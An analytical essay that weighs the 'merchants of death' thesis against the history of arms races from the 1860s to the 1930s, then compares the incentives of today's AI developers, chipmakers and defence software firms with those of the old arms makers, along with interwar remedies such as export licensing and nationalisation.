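Private industry mattered more in the 1860s, when Prussia and France competed on the quality of their weapons as well as the size of their armies. Prussia's guns had proved inferior to Austria's in the war of 1866, so it replaced them with Krupp's steel breech-loaders, which France failed to match. The new guns made the Prussian army more dangerous, though Bismarck decided how to use it. Krupp had sold artillery to both Prussia and Austria before the 1866 war, and agreed only very reluctantly not to sell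 guns against the Prussian government's wishes.

Stevenson thinks the land race was necessary for the war of 1914 but not sufficient to explain it. If he is right, the strong form of the thesis depends only on whether the land race would have happened without the arms makers, and his own evidence strongly suggests that it would have.

### Tirpitz, taxes and battleships

Stevenson suspects that lobbying mattered more for navies than for armies, but little even for navies. Guns, armour and engines made up much of a fleet's cost, and private firms supplied most of them. Even so, historians of the Anglo-German naval race usually begin with Admiral Tirpitz and what he hoped to gain from a fleet.

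Echevarria's *Strategy and Arms Races* (2015) presents the German naval programme as an attempt at coercion. Tirpitz wanted two large warships for every three British ones, to make war unacceptably risky for Britain and push it into sharing power overseas. He had domestic hopes too. Epkenhans's *Schlachtflottenbau und Werftindustrie 1897-1914* (2004) describes the belief that prosperity and a successful, glorious foreign policy would absorb the social and political shocks of rapid industrial growth.

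Arms makers have no part in Echevarria's account. This is only weak evidence that they lacked influence, since a historian studying strategy has little reason to look for lobbyists. Epkenhans did study the firms, and he still concludes in *Krupp and the Imperial German Navy, 1898-1914* (2000) that politics and military officials defined the arms race.

His work also suggests that Tirpitz recruited the shipbuilders more than they recruited him. He regarded the industry as an ally and gave private yards almost two-thirds of the navy's warship orders, up from about half before 1898. Private yards were also cheaper than the navy's own, and warships earned them less than people often assume. But in 1918 Vice Admiral Paul Behncke wrote in his diary that people said Tirpitz had been in the hands of big industry, and that industrialists "do nothing for nothing". Behncke was hardly neutral, because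 the industrialist Hugo Stinnes and others had forced him out of Tirpitz's old post within a day.

A shortage of money in Germany did much to end the naval race. Germany struggled to match Britain's shipyards while also paying for a larger army and its first military aircraft, and Echevarria notes that German battleship building declined after 1912. The cost of ships and then soldiers pushed the German government into deficit. It had to pay for the 1913 army law with a one-off tax on wealth, which passed only with Socialist votes. Krupp and the shipyards had every reason to want the naval programme to continue at full speed, but the government couldn't afford it.

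A firm might also speed up a race by inventing something that every navy then has to buy. 1914-1918-online calls technology the engine of the competition and rivalry between states its fuel. But states often did the inventing. Stevenson names France's 75-millimetre field gun and HMS *Dreadnought* as products of government initiative. Private firms built many of the ships that followed *Dreadnought*, but the Admiralty had created the need for them.

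Historians disagree about how much power the British arms firms had. Spear (2023), in the *Conclusions* to her history of Armstrongs and Vickers, finds that the two companies occasionally got their way with the government but usually didn't. They failed to obtain more spending on weapons or to prevent inquiries into their behaviour. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis think the firms were stronger than this before 1914. They borrow the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's idea of "countervailing power", in which businesses build networks that stop a powerful customer from dictating terms.

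Both views could be right, because a company can bargain well over contracts and still have little say in how many ships the country wants. An arms race depends mainly on that number. Mulliner's failed campaign fits Spear's verdict, but Vickers's reports from German shipyards fit it less well, because they reached the officials who were deciding how many dreadnoughts to request.

### Between the wars

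After the First World War, the arms makers lost most of their customers. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* quotes an older judgment that the British industry "reached the verge of extinction". Edgerton thinks this tradition badly understates what was left. He counts at least 84,000 people making arms in Britain before rearmament, about 20,000 of them at Vickers. But even on his figures, the firms could not stop the government from cutting their orders when it no longer felt threatened.

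According to Packard, the war had shown that ordinary engineering firms could mass-produce weapons, so British planners came to think they needed specialist arms makers less. He finds that this belief damaged relations between the arms firms and the state more than disarmament did. Vickers then led a reorganisation of the industry, with hesitant support from the Bank of England, and British firms kept a large share of the world market. Packard sees them as having followed their own successful strategy in peacetime, not as victims.

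Grant also finds that governments put national interests ahead of the firms' concerns, but this did not mean they restrained sales. He reports that Britain granted more than 400 licences a year to export war material between 1931 and 1937, and refused only 27 in that period. The Foreign Office, advised by the armed forces, decided each case according to its view of national policy. It evidently thought most sales were harmless or useful to Britain. A critic of the arms trade could reasonably argue that this made the state a partner in the business.

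Grant thinks the interwar critics were roughly right in general but often wrong in their details. The clearest example is their story about Škoda and Hitler. Engelbrecht described Škoda, by then a Czechoslovak company, as "another octopus with many tentacles" in Schneider's empire, and accused the two companies of selling Hitler hundreds of tanks. In *Merchants of Death*, he and Hanighen also claimed that Eugène Schneider had financed Hitler through two Germans who were supposedly directors of Škoda. No evidence for these claims has turned up since.

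If the story had been true, it would have been one of the best cases for the strong form, because a French arms maker would have helped create the enemy that France then had to arm against. Hitler did eventually get Škoda's tanks, but by occupying Czechoslovakia in 1939.

The assumption that Schneider controlled Škoda outlasted the story. Historians went on treating Škoda as an extension of Schneider, and Schneider as an extension of the French government, so they counted Škoda's orders in Romania or Yugoslavia as French successes. Grant objects that a majority shareholder such as Schneider may have only the illusion of control. If Škoda's managers made their own decisions, its sales in eastern Europe are poor evidence of what either Schneider or the French government wanted.

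The German state made the decision to rearm in the 1930s. The Treaty of Versailles had tightly restricted Germany's arms industry. Epkenhans reports that between 1920 and 1925 the Allies had 9,173 machines destroyed at Krupp, or 44.5 percent of all the machines in its artillery and munitions workshops, and that the company turned to making locomotives, cash registers and cooking pots. Some military work continued in secret, with the army's encouragement. But Germany rearmed on a large scale only after Hitler took power in 1933 and made it a priority.

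Many German companies cooperated eagerly with Nazi rearmament and made large profits from it. But the government set its pace and overrode owners who got in the way, which suggests that arms makers were not in charge. The government forced Hugo Junkers to give up control of his aircraft company. In 1937 it founded a steel company, the Hermann Göring Works, because private steelmakers objected to using low-grade German ore.

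### Races without private arms makers

If private profit caused arms races, countries whose governments made their own weapons should have been less inclined to join them. France fits this prediction poorly. Just before the First World War, its state arsenals employed about three in four of its arms workers, yet it lengthened military service in 1913 and approved a large sum for new equipment.

The French case shows only that a country can join an arms race without a large private arms industry of its own. France was reacting to Germany, where Krupp was a private company, and a private arms maker in one country could in principle cause a state arsenal in another to expand.

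The Soviet Union had no private arms makers, but it gave arms production a high priority from the late 1920s, and by the mid-1930s the Red Army had more tanks than any other army. Private firms abroad did help. The T-26, one of its main tanks, was developed from a model that Vickers-Armstrongs had sold to Moscow in 1930 with a licence to build it. The sale probably saved Soviet designers time, which is the sort of effect the weak form describes, but it doesn't explain why Stalin wanted thousands of tanks.

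The Sino-Soviet rivalry is a better test of the thesis because the state owned every arms factory in both countries. In the 1960s and 1970s the Soviet Union and China massed troops along their common border, and they fought there in 1969. Ideology, territory and fear of invasion were enough to produce a military build-up without anyone selling weapons for profit.

Such cases seriously weaken the strong form of the thesis as a general claim, because they show that states can race without private arms makers. They don't rule out that a particular race depended on a particular firm. Anyone who claims that one did has to name the race and the firm, and show that the usual causes would not have been enough on their own.

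They count much less against the weak form of the thesis. France raced with mostly state-owned arsenals, but it might have raced harder if it had depended on a private arms maker like Krupp. To find out, a historian would want to compare two similar states facing similar threats, one with private suppliers and one without.

Germany comes closer than most countries to offering such a comparison, between its army and its navy. Epkenhans estimates that the army's workshops could meet about 40 percent of its current needs, whereas the navy depended on Krupp for guns and armour. The navy grew much faster than the army from 1898 until about 1911, as the weak form would predict, but the government had deliberately put the navy first. Stevenson adds that the War Ministry resisted a larger army because it feared that the extra recruits would be less reliable if the army had to put down unrest at home.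 These other causes make it impossible to isolate the effect of private supply.

Public ownership also leaves some of the old motives in place. The managers and workers of a state arsenal want orders too, and generals want larger budgets. Nikita Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that when he and President Eisenhower talked in 1959, they found that commanders in both countries asked for money by pointing to what the other side was building. Part of what the interwar critics blamed on profit may therefore be common to any organisation that depends on military spending.

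Arms exports didn't need private salesmen either. In a 2012 essay on the history of the arms traffic, Grant explains that the Cold War trade consisted mainly of deals between governments, and that the United States and the Soviet Union supplied two-thirds of the arms imported by less developed countries from 1973 to 1980. Private companies made the American weapons, while state factories made the Soviet ones. Both superpowers armed other countries for political reasons, and on a far larger scale than Zaharoff had. Developing countries ordered $258 billion worth of arms between 1978 and 1985.

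### Small buyers

Arms makers probably had more influence in countries that could not make modern weapons. A single battleship could change the balance between two small navies, and a poor government might need the seller to arrange a loan before it could order one. Such a government would also have had few experts of its own to check a salesman's claims. The firms needed these customers too. Grant calls Russia, the Ottoman Empire and the Balkans together the world's most important arms market between 1860 and 1914.

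Grant's *Rulers, Guns, and Money* (2007) is the main study of this trade. Its publisher describes it in terms close to the merchants-of-death thesis, saying that the firms pursued their own interests, persuaded their home governments that arms sales brought prestige and influence, and so fed a trade that led to an arms race and finally to war. Grant's own conclusion is more restrained. Engel's 2008 review quotes his view that historians should emphasise "domestic agency over foreign manipulation" in explaining why arms imports grew, meaning that the buyers mostly knew what they wanted.

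Both descriptions could be partly true of Latin America. Grant's book covers the naval race between Argentina and Chile in the 1890s. In an endorsement that AbeBooks reproduces, the military historian Geoffrey Wawro says that the region's governments admitted their arms purchases were foolish but carried on, "driven by pride, patriotism, and graft". The pride and patriotism came from the buyers, but the graft also involved sellers, who paid the bribes.

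Ethiopia is a stronger example of a buyer in control, because King Menelik played his suppliers off against one another. In the 1880s Italian officials supplied him with rifles because they hoped to gain political influence over him, and no arms maker was pressing the Italian government to do so. French private traders, meanwhile, sold him old weapons at a markup of 400 to 500 percent. In 1895 he sent a mission to Paris solely to arrange the shipment of more arms, and the following year his army defeated the Italians at Adwa.

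China after the fall of the empire is a better case for the critics. Grant counts 1,300 warlords fighting 140 wars there between 1912 and 1928. The United States, Britain and France imposed an arms embargo in 1919, but many other countries did not join it, and private dealers did good business. Most of the dealers had no formal connection with a government or a manufacturer. The warlords were fighting because central authority had collapsed, not because of the dealers. But the dealers probably helped to prolong the conflict by keeping weapons available, which is enough to support the weak form of the thesis.

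Grant also calls Zaharoff's submarine sales to Greece and the Ottoman Empire a "one-man arms race". That is too strong, because the few boats he sold were barely usable and started no lasting competition.

### What the records leave out

Much of this remains uncertain because historians know little about what went on inside the firms. Trebilcock called the great gun-makers "the most shadowy of tycoons". There are now good business histories of Vickers, Krupp, Škoda and Schneider, but Grant finds that most contain little about arms exports or the years between the wars.

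Even basic figures are in dispute. Grant puts war material at 54 percent of Krupp's output just before the First World War, while Epkenhans puts arms at just under 40 percent of its turnover in 1914, though they may be counting different things. Estimates of the German arms industry's total workforce range from 156,000 to 212,000.

The gaps could lead historians to overestimate or underestimate arms makers' influence. Agents' letters, which tend to survive because an inquiry seized them, may exaggerate what the agents achieved. A director who persuaded a minister over dinner would probably have left no record in the company's files or the ministry's. Stevenson could look for the motives behind army laws in the confidential papers of several great powers, but a similar study of small buyers would need equivalent papers from countries such as Serbia and Peru.

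## How AI developers' incentives differ from those of arms makers

According to Grant, war material made up 54 percent of Krupp's output just before the First World War and between 70 and 90 percent during it. Krupp did better when governments felt threatened. The largest AI developers earn almost nothing from armed forces. This is a weaker reason to expect less pressure from them than it seems, because some arms makers of the 1930s also earned very little from weapons, and because the developers are in a race of their own.

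### Revenue from governments

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic's was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). At that rate, the two would take in $108 billion a year. The agreements they signed with the Pentagon in 2025 were worth at most $200 million each. If the Pentagon had paid both in full in one year, it would have supplied about 0.4 percent of their revenue. This estimate leaves out other agencies and OpenAI's 2026 agreement for classified work, but the government would still be a minor customer if its true share were ten times as high.

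Palantir, by contrast, got about half of its revenue that quarter from governments, close to Krupp's peacetime share of war material. Its revenue was $2.313 billion, of which $1.168 billion came from commercial customers, according to *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), an account of its earnings call on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Its military share is lower than its government share because civilian agencies also buy its software.

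| Company | Revenue | Government or military part |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | $2.3 billion, July–September 2026 | About 49.5 percent from governments |
| OpenAI | $10 billion, July–September 2026 | 2025 Pentagon agreement: at most 0.5 percent of a year's revenue |
| Anthropic | $17 billion, July–September 2026 | 2025 Pentagon agreement: at most 0.3 percent, before the Pentagon excluded the company |
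| Google (Alphabet) | About $400 billion in 2025 | 2025 Pentagon agreement: at most 0.05 percent |
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion, quarter to 25 October 2026 | Roughly a tenth from national AI projects, by a 2025 forecast |

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August 2025 that "sovereign AI" would bring in more than $20 billion that year. The term covers computing that countries build under their own control. This part of Nvidia's business is the most like an arms maker's, since a small country may order chips for fear of falling behind. But not all the buyers are governments, and few of the projects are military.

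Between the wars, companies took part in arms politics even when military sales were a small share of their business. Du Pont, like many of the American forces' largest suppliers, was a mainly civilian business. In 1932, when a congressman proposed an international agreement to renounce arms exports, du Pont's representatives helped to line up the War and Navy Departments against it, the U.S. Senate committee found. AI developers can also cite national security to ask for things other than military orders, as du Pont did with chemical tariffs. OpenAI cited China in asking for faster construction of data centres, which would be worth far more to it than $200 million.

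AI companies with plenty of civilian customers may still pursue military contracts, even small ones. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its cumbersome contracts. Companies that answer questions about defence work are probably keener on it than most, so the finding may overstate the industry's interest.

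### Reasons for weaker pressure

A salesman for Federal Laboratories, an American maker of tear gas, complained of being in a business "where a fellow has to wish for trouble to make a living". People who sell Claude or ChatGPT rarely have to wish for trouble. Businesses supplied 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue by June 2026, according to PitchBook (2026), and more than 1,000 of them were paying over $1 million a year. If China trains a better model, a bank that uses Claude to write software has no reason to use Claude more, and might even switch to the Chinese model.

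These customers worry more about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40 percent said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent.

The War Department once encouraged arms exports, but an AI developer that persuades Washington its model is a strategic weapon may lose the right to sell it abroad. Developers with foreign customers therefore have a reason to be careful about how they describe their products. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline, according to Fortune (2026).

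A war over Taiwan would also be disastrous for almost every large AI company. The island makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and the historian Niall Ferguson thinks control of the Taiwan Strait would be the most obvious pre-emptive move for a China that feared American AI. Ferguson (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, adds that Beijing could attempt this without an invasion, for example by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. Krupp made far more guns once war began, whereas Nvidia might have hardly any new chips to sell. But this gives AI companies a reason to fear war, not an arms race. A long, nervous peace in which both countries keep building data centres would suit Nvidia very well. Pierre du Pont's similar argument had the same weakness.

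Some founders and employees also believe their own products could be catastrophic. Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said some people inside the company shared the concern. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so the warning alone is weak evidence of sincerity.

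Anthropic's structure is better evidence, because it puts legal limits on the pursuit of profit. The company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that generally elects a majority of the directors and whose members have no financial stake. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The directors of Vickers faced no comparable restraints. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he sees as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. He also thinks the company played down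 both the danger and how much it would sacrifice for safety.

The AI companies also want different things. Chipmakers and developers disagree over sales to China, and developers would gain from cheaper chips, while Nvidia gains when developers bid against one another. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on the high price of computing capacity bought at short notice. The industry therefore gives politicians several competing accounts of the national interest, which makes it harder for any one company to dominate policy.

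### A race between companies

Ferguson distinguishes two barely controlled AI races, one among about five companies and the other between the United States and China. The companies would still race each other if China dropped out. They compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, and visibly respond to one another. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI regained momentum in the third quarter with new models and steep price cuts while Anthropic's growth slowed. Anthropic said lower prices and discounts had cost it about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Statisticians have struggled to find reactions this clear in the military budgets of rival states.

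Interwar arms makers often colluded rather than competing, as Britain's warship builders did, so they had little reason to hurry. Competing AI developers cut prices and release products sooner. They treat their customers better than the colluding arms makers did, but they probably speed up the technology more.

The developers also believe that winning could bring enormous gains, because the dominance doctrine's reasoning about a small lead applies to companies as well as countries. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that helps to build its own successors, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Krupp also wanted to sell better guns than Schneider, but its guns could not help to design later ones.

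Private competition can produce a strategic weapon that no government ordered. The Admiralty decided how many dreadnoughts to build, but Anthropic developed its AI model Mythos with investors' money. An early version found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an attacker with ordinary access take full control of a computer. Anthropic estimated that others would match it within six to eighteen months.

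Ferguson thinks Beijing has good reason to fear facing such a tool before it has its own. He offers little evidence of how Chinese leaders reacted, beyond an article in which the head of state security called for research into the risks of frontier technologies. Still, the mechanism is plausible and could work without lobbying. In Richardson's equations, competition among American companies adds to *g*, the standing US demand, and China may respond to the result.

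Ferguson compares the companies to the Mafia families in *The Godfather* and argues that an arms-control agreement between the two governments would reduce the companies' need to compete so ruthlessly. This seems optimistic, because unless the agreement also restricted development inside the United States, OpenAI would still want to overtake Anthropic. The agreement would, however, take away one of the companies' best arguments in Washington.

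### Spending and debt

Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Most of the increase is for AI. AI developers have made long-term commitments to buy computing power from cloud companies and others. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

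Such commitments put Anthropic in much the same position as Armstrongs with its new shipyard, because Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing quickly for years. Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion on its operations in a single quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. A company that depends on investors to cover such losses would find it very hard to announce that it was slowing down.

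Lenders are now exposed as well. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Bank of England had warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Ferguson estimates that if the biggest spenders put in $9 trillion over five years, a 10 percent return would require $900 billion of annual profit, and perhaps $2.7 trillion of annual revenue.

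Disappointing sales to businesses would push AI companies towards government work, but investors could also stop funding them. A shortage of money did much to end Germany's naval race with Britain, and an AI crash could slow American development more abruptly than any treaty now under discussion. The old arms makers were better protected against a loss of investor confidence because their main customers were governments, which could raise taxes.

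### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 within a week.

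Anthropic had explained why it builds advanced AI in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, before the statement appeared. It called its strategy a calculated bet and argued that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less. It also conceded that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. Its view of slowing down follows from this. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other developers did not, but would limit the pace of development only if the whole industry did.

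Arms makers also said that someone else would make the sale if they refused. Anthropic's version of this argument is more demanding because it depends on two conditions. Its rivals must be about to develop the same capabilities anyway, so that its own work speeds up development only a little. They must also be unlikely to take the same care, or Anthropic's presence would add little safety.

There is some evidence for the first condition. Ferguson thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may soon have matched Mythos, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't far ahead of what others would have built. But the price cuts and competing releases suggest that each leading company makes the others move faster, so removing one might slow them all. The second condition is harder to judge. Anthropic initially limited Mythos to a group of more than 50 large organisations so that they could repair their software. Ferguson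 calls this a threat to rivals disguised as a precaution, though it could easily have been both.

Anthropic is therefore racing towards something it considers dangerous, as the statement says, and the company hardly denies it. Whether this makes the world less safe depends on how rivals would have behaved without Anthropic, which nobody has been able to measure. The weak form of the merchants-of-death thesis fits reasonably well, since a strong competitor probably speeds up the race between companies. The strong form does not fit, because OpenAI and Google were already competing when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

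Henry Carse, president of the arms maker Electric Boat, faced a similar choice in South America. He recognised that the weapons Peru wanted would not ensure victory over Chile and would "tend more to bring conflict to a point", but his company sold them anyway. Carse doesn't seem to have argued that Peru was safer buying from him than from a less scrupulous seller. Anthropic does make that kind of argument, and it has published its warnings, so outsiders can at least hold the company to them.

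### Defence software firms

Palantir resembles the old arms makers much more closely than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Its sales to the American government nearly doubled in a year, to about $950 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界. Its American commercial sales grew even faster and overtook its government sales for the first time (Dina, 2026, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*). Palantir therefore depends on governments for a shrinking share of its revenue, but it has more government revenue to lose than ever.

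Palantir also campaigns for rearmament. Shyam Sankar, one of its senior executives, promises in the subtitle of his book *Mobilize* to reboot American industry and "Stop World War III". Ferguson describes him as the most enthusiastic supporter of the Pentagon's AI acceleration strategy, which Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026. Sankar may well be right that American industry is unprepared. But his company would profit from the spending he recommends, so it would be sensible to respond as the Admiralty did to Mulliner in 1906, by seeking confirmation from somebody without a stake.

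These firms' advertising can also alarm a rival country. During the war with Iran in 2026, newspapers described Palantir's Maven system as the software "brain" of an American campaign that struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Ferguson thinks such reports almost certainly both exaggerate the importance of AI and frighten America's adversaries. In Richardson's equations, this fear raises the rival's *k*. A company can have this effect without mentioning China if it oversells its own product, as Armstrong may have done with the *Esmeralda*.

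Anduril's incentives are even closer to those of a traditional arms maker, since it makes autonomous weapons and has no large civilian business. A lasting agreement to limit such weapons would threaten much of what it sells but would be a minor inconvenience for Google. When orders fall, software firms have less idle plant than shipyards do, but Anduril has factories, and both companies have investors who expect growth.

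### Which companies fit which charge

The old accusation combined several complaints, and no kind of AI company fits all of them.

| Type of company | Closest match with the old charge | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Selling to rival countries | Most sales are civilian, and Washington can block them |
| Cloud companies | Needing customers for expensive capacity | They built it mainly for commercial demand |
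| Model developers | Using alarm about a rival to win favours at home; opposing some limits | They earn little from armed forces, and some have asked for regulation |
| Defence software firms | Pressing their own government to buy more for war | They are still small beside the large contractors and cloud companies |

Nvidia also supplies every side in the race between companies, and the comparison with Vickers and Electric Boat works better there than it does for China. When machine guns were scarce, salesmen could push Bolivia to order quickly by warning that Paraguay would otherwise get them. A developer short of chips has the same fear about its competitors, even if Nvidia does nothing to encourage it.

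The merchants-of-death accusation fits model developers least well. Critics of the arms makers imagined a supplier who took no part in the rivalry and profited from both sides' fear. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are themselves competitors, and would fear falling behind even if no government were buying.

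## Interwar remedies and their counterparts for AI companies

Interwar governments tried to restrain private arms makers by licensing exports, nationalising factories, limiting profits, publishing figures on the arms trade and negotiating treaties to control it. Some of these remedies already have counterparts for AI companies, and critics have proposed others.

| Remedy | What it could stop | Interwar example | Nearest AI measure |
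|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Selling to rivals | Britain's 1921 order; US Neutrality Act of 1935 | American chip licences; China's draft controls |
| Public ownership | Any pressure that comes from private profit | France's nationalisations of 1936 | Public shareholdings, nationalisation or a state AI project |
| Profit limits | Exaggerating threats and pressing the home government for orders | 10 percent cap on US naval contracts | Capped returns for investors; taxes on AI companies |
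| Publicity | Exaggeration and secret lobbying | The League's arms trade yearbook | Reports on large training runs; lobbying disclosure |
| Treaties | Selling to rivals, and expansion on both sides | The 1925 arms traffic convention | An agreement between the United States and China |

### Export licences and registration

In March 1921 Britain banned the export of most arms without a licence from the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce. Grant finds that the main motive was colonial security, as officials wanted to keep surplus weapons from the war away from anti-colonial and communist groups. A company with a general licence could ship anywhere except Russia, China, colonial Africa, and Germany and its former allies Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria.

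Britain refused 27 licence applications between 1931 and 1937 while granting more than 400 a year, a refusal rate of about 1%. The system probably stopped more sales than this, because companies may not have applied for those they expected the government to block. But officials had no duty to consider whether a sale would lead the buyer's neighbour to arm.

The Royal Commission wanted officials to ask whether each export was desirable, but the government refused. Its reply appears in the League of Nations' *National Supervision of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938), a collection of governments' accounts of their own controls. The government said that foreign competitors would take the orders and that choosing between buyers would cause diplomatic friction. It also wanted exports to keep factories working, because Britain had a small army in peacetime but might suddenly need a large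 one. It did agree to require a specific licence for each export of military aircraft, which companies could previously send to most countries under a general licence.

The Neutrality Act of 31 August 1935 created a National Munitions Control Board (U.S. Congress, 1935). Anyone who made, imported or exported arms had to register with the Secretary of State and obtain a licence for each shipment abroad. Under the 1937 version of the law, registered companies also had to keep records for inspection, and the government could not buy arms from unregistered companies. The board gave Congress an annual report of the companies' names and licence details, much of which the Nye Committee had needed subpoenas to learn.

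However, the board had to grant a licence unless the export would break a law or a treaty. It could record arms sales to two neighbouring countries that feared each other, but it could not refuse the sales because of that fear. The law became restrictive only when the president proclaimed that a war existed, which cancelled all licences for arms exports to the countries fighting.

An embargo of this kind favours the side that is already better armed. Italy invaded Ethiopia about five weeks after the act passed, and the American embargo applied to both countries. Italy made its own aircraft and tanks, while Ethiopia had to import almost all its modern weapons. In the Spanish Civil War, the United States refused to sell arms to either side, but Germany and Italy supplied General Franco's rebels. When Japan attacked China in 1937, Roosevelt avoided invoking the act, partly because China depended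 more on imported weapons than Japan did.

According to the League of Nations papers, Denmark had a stricter rule, licensing arms exports only to countries that were neither at war nor in a situation likely to lead to war. This came much closer to addressing arms races, but it would also have stopped a threatened country from buying weapons before an attack.

American chip controls avoid the problem of treating both sides alike, because they openly aim to keep China behind. They are also much stricter than the British system was. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about a quarter of the AI chips that companies had asked to sell to China, although some other requests may still have been pending. Licensing officers can refuse a chip sale on national security grounds, whereas the munitions board of 1935 could not refuse a rifle sale on those grounds.

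AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but lets foreigners use them through websites and apps. According to ChinaTalk, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect. The draft would therefore give the Chinese government a record of exports, as the munitions board gave the US government, while still letting foreigners have most of the benefits.

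Both governments use licensing to protect their own position, as Britain did. Licensing can stop a company from arming its own country's rival, but it is much less likely to stop a sale that worsens a rivalry between two other countries, unless the exporting government sees a danger to itself.

Licensing also makes countries that have no suppliers of their own depend on countries that do. The League Covenant recognised this problem for arms. Indonesia and Brazil now face a version of it under the American chip rule of November 2026.

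### State ownership of arms factories

Public ownership was meant to remove the motive for all the firms' alleged misconduct, since a state factory has no shareholders who gain from a war scare. Four of the seven senators on the Nye Committee, including Nye, wanted the government to own plants to make warships, armour plate and shells, and enough capacity to make the powder and small arms it needed. The other three preferred strict control of private companies, and Congress did not adopt the majority's plan.

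The British Royal Commission doubted that nationalisation would remove the profit motive. It argued that if every country made arms a state monopoly, governments would still sell them at a profit to countries without arms factories. The money might go to taxpayers, but "the inducement would remain". The Commission also thought private companies were better at keeping capacity in reserve, because they could use the same workers and machines for civilian products when military orders fell, whereas it expected an idle state factory to be expensive and soon out of date.

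In France, Léon Blum's left-wing Popular Front government passed a law on 11 August 1936 that let ministers nationalise arms factories in return for compensation. Companies that stayed private needed a licence, which lasted at most five years and which the government could revoke. Their salesmen and publicity agents also needed permission to work. This requirement was one of the few interwar measures aimed directly at the people who might spread alarm.

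The Spectator's *France and the War Industries* (1936) noted that many arms firms, such as Renault, mostly made other things, a difficulty that British defenders of private manufacture called insuperable. France dealt with this by taking over individual workshops. Renault lost its tank works at Issy-les-Moulineaux but kept its car factories.

This made the nationalisations smaller than they sounded. Garraud (2005), in *La politique française de réarmement de 1936 à 1940*, counts only seven land armaments companies and about 10,000 workers affected, while some 4,000 arms companies remained private. Separating a workshop from its parent company also let the owner obstruct the change. Schneider and the mortar maker Brandt lured staff away, removed plans and built walls to isolate the workshops they had lost.

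The government went further with aircraft. It merged most airframe makers into six national companies and held a majority of the shares in each. Unlike the army and navy, the Air Ministry had no experienced engineers who could run expropriated factories, so it put leading manufacturers such as Henry Potez and Marcel Bloch in charge of national companies and let them keep their design offices as private businesses.

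### Whether nationalisation slowed French rearmament

The introduction to the 1936 law presented it as a step towards international control of armaments, but in practice France used nationalisation to help it arm. On 7 September, less than four weeks after passing the law, the same government adopted a four-year rearmament programme worth 14 billion francs in response to Germany's move into the Rhineland. Frankenstein, in *State interference and rearmament in France 1935-1939*, concludes that private enterprise had evidently failed to meet the need, so the state became both manufacturer and banker.

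The state also took over some of the selling. A new office handled foreign sales for the national aircraft companies, and the War Department planned similar export organisations. Foreign orders could still help keep French factories busy, as the British commissioners had expected.

French aircraft production then fell, from 569 planes delivered to the air force in 1936 to 418 in 1937, though more of the later planes were large bombers. By the end of 1937 Germany was building aircraft about six times as fast. Nationalisation probably caused some of the French decline, because the takeovers disrupted work while officials made inventories and reorganised factories.

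A shortage of money did more lasting damage. The industry spent only 116 million francs on new plant and equipment in 1937. After the government decided to pay for mass production in 1938, output rose from about 50 planes a month early that year to 73 in December and 100 in January 1939. The air minister expected 200 in April, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *French Warplanes* (1939). Output rose while the state still owned the same companies, which is good evidence that state ownership was not the main obstacle.

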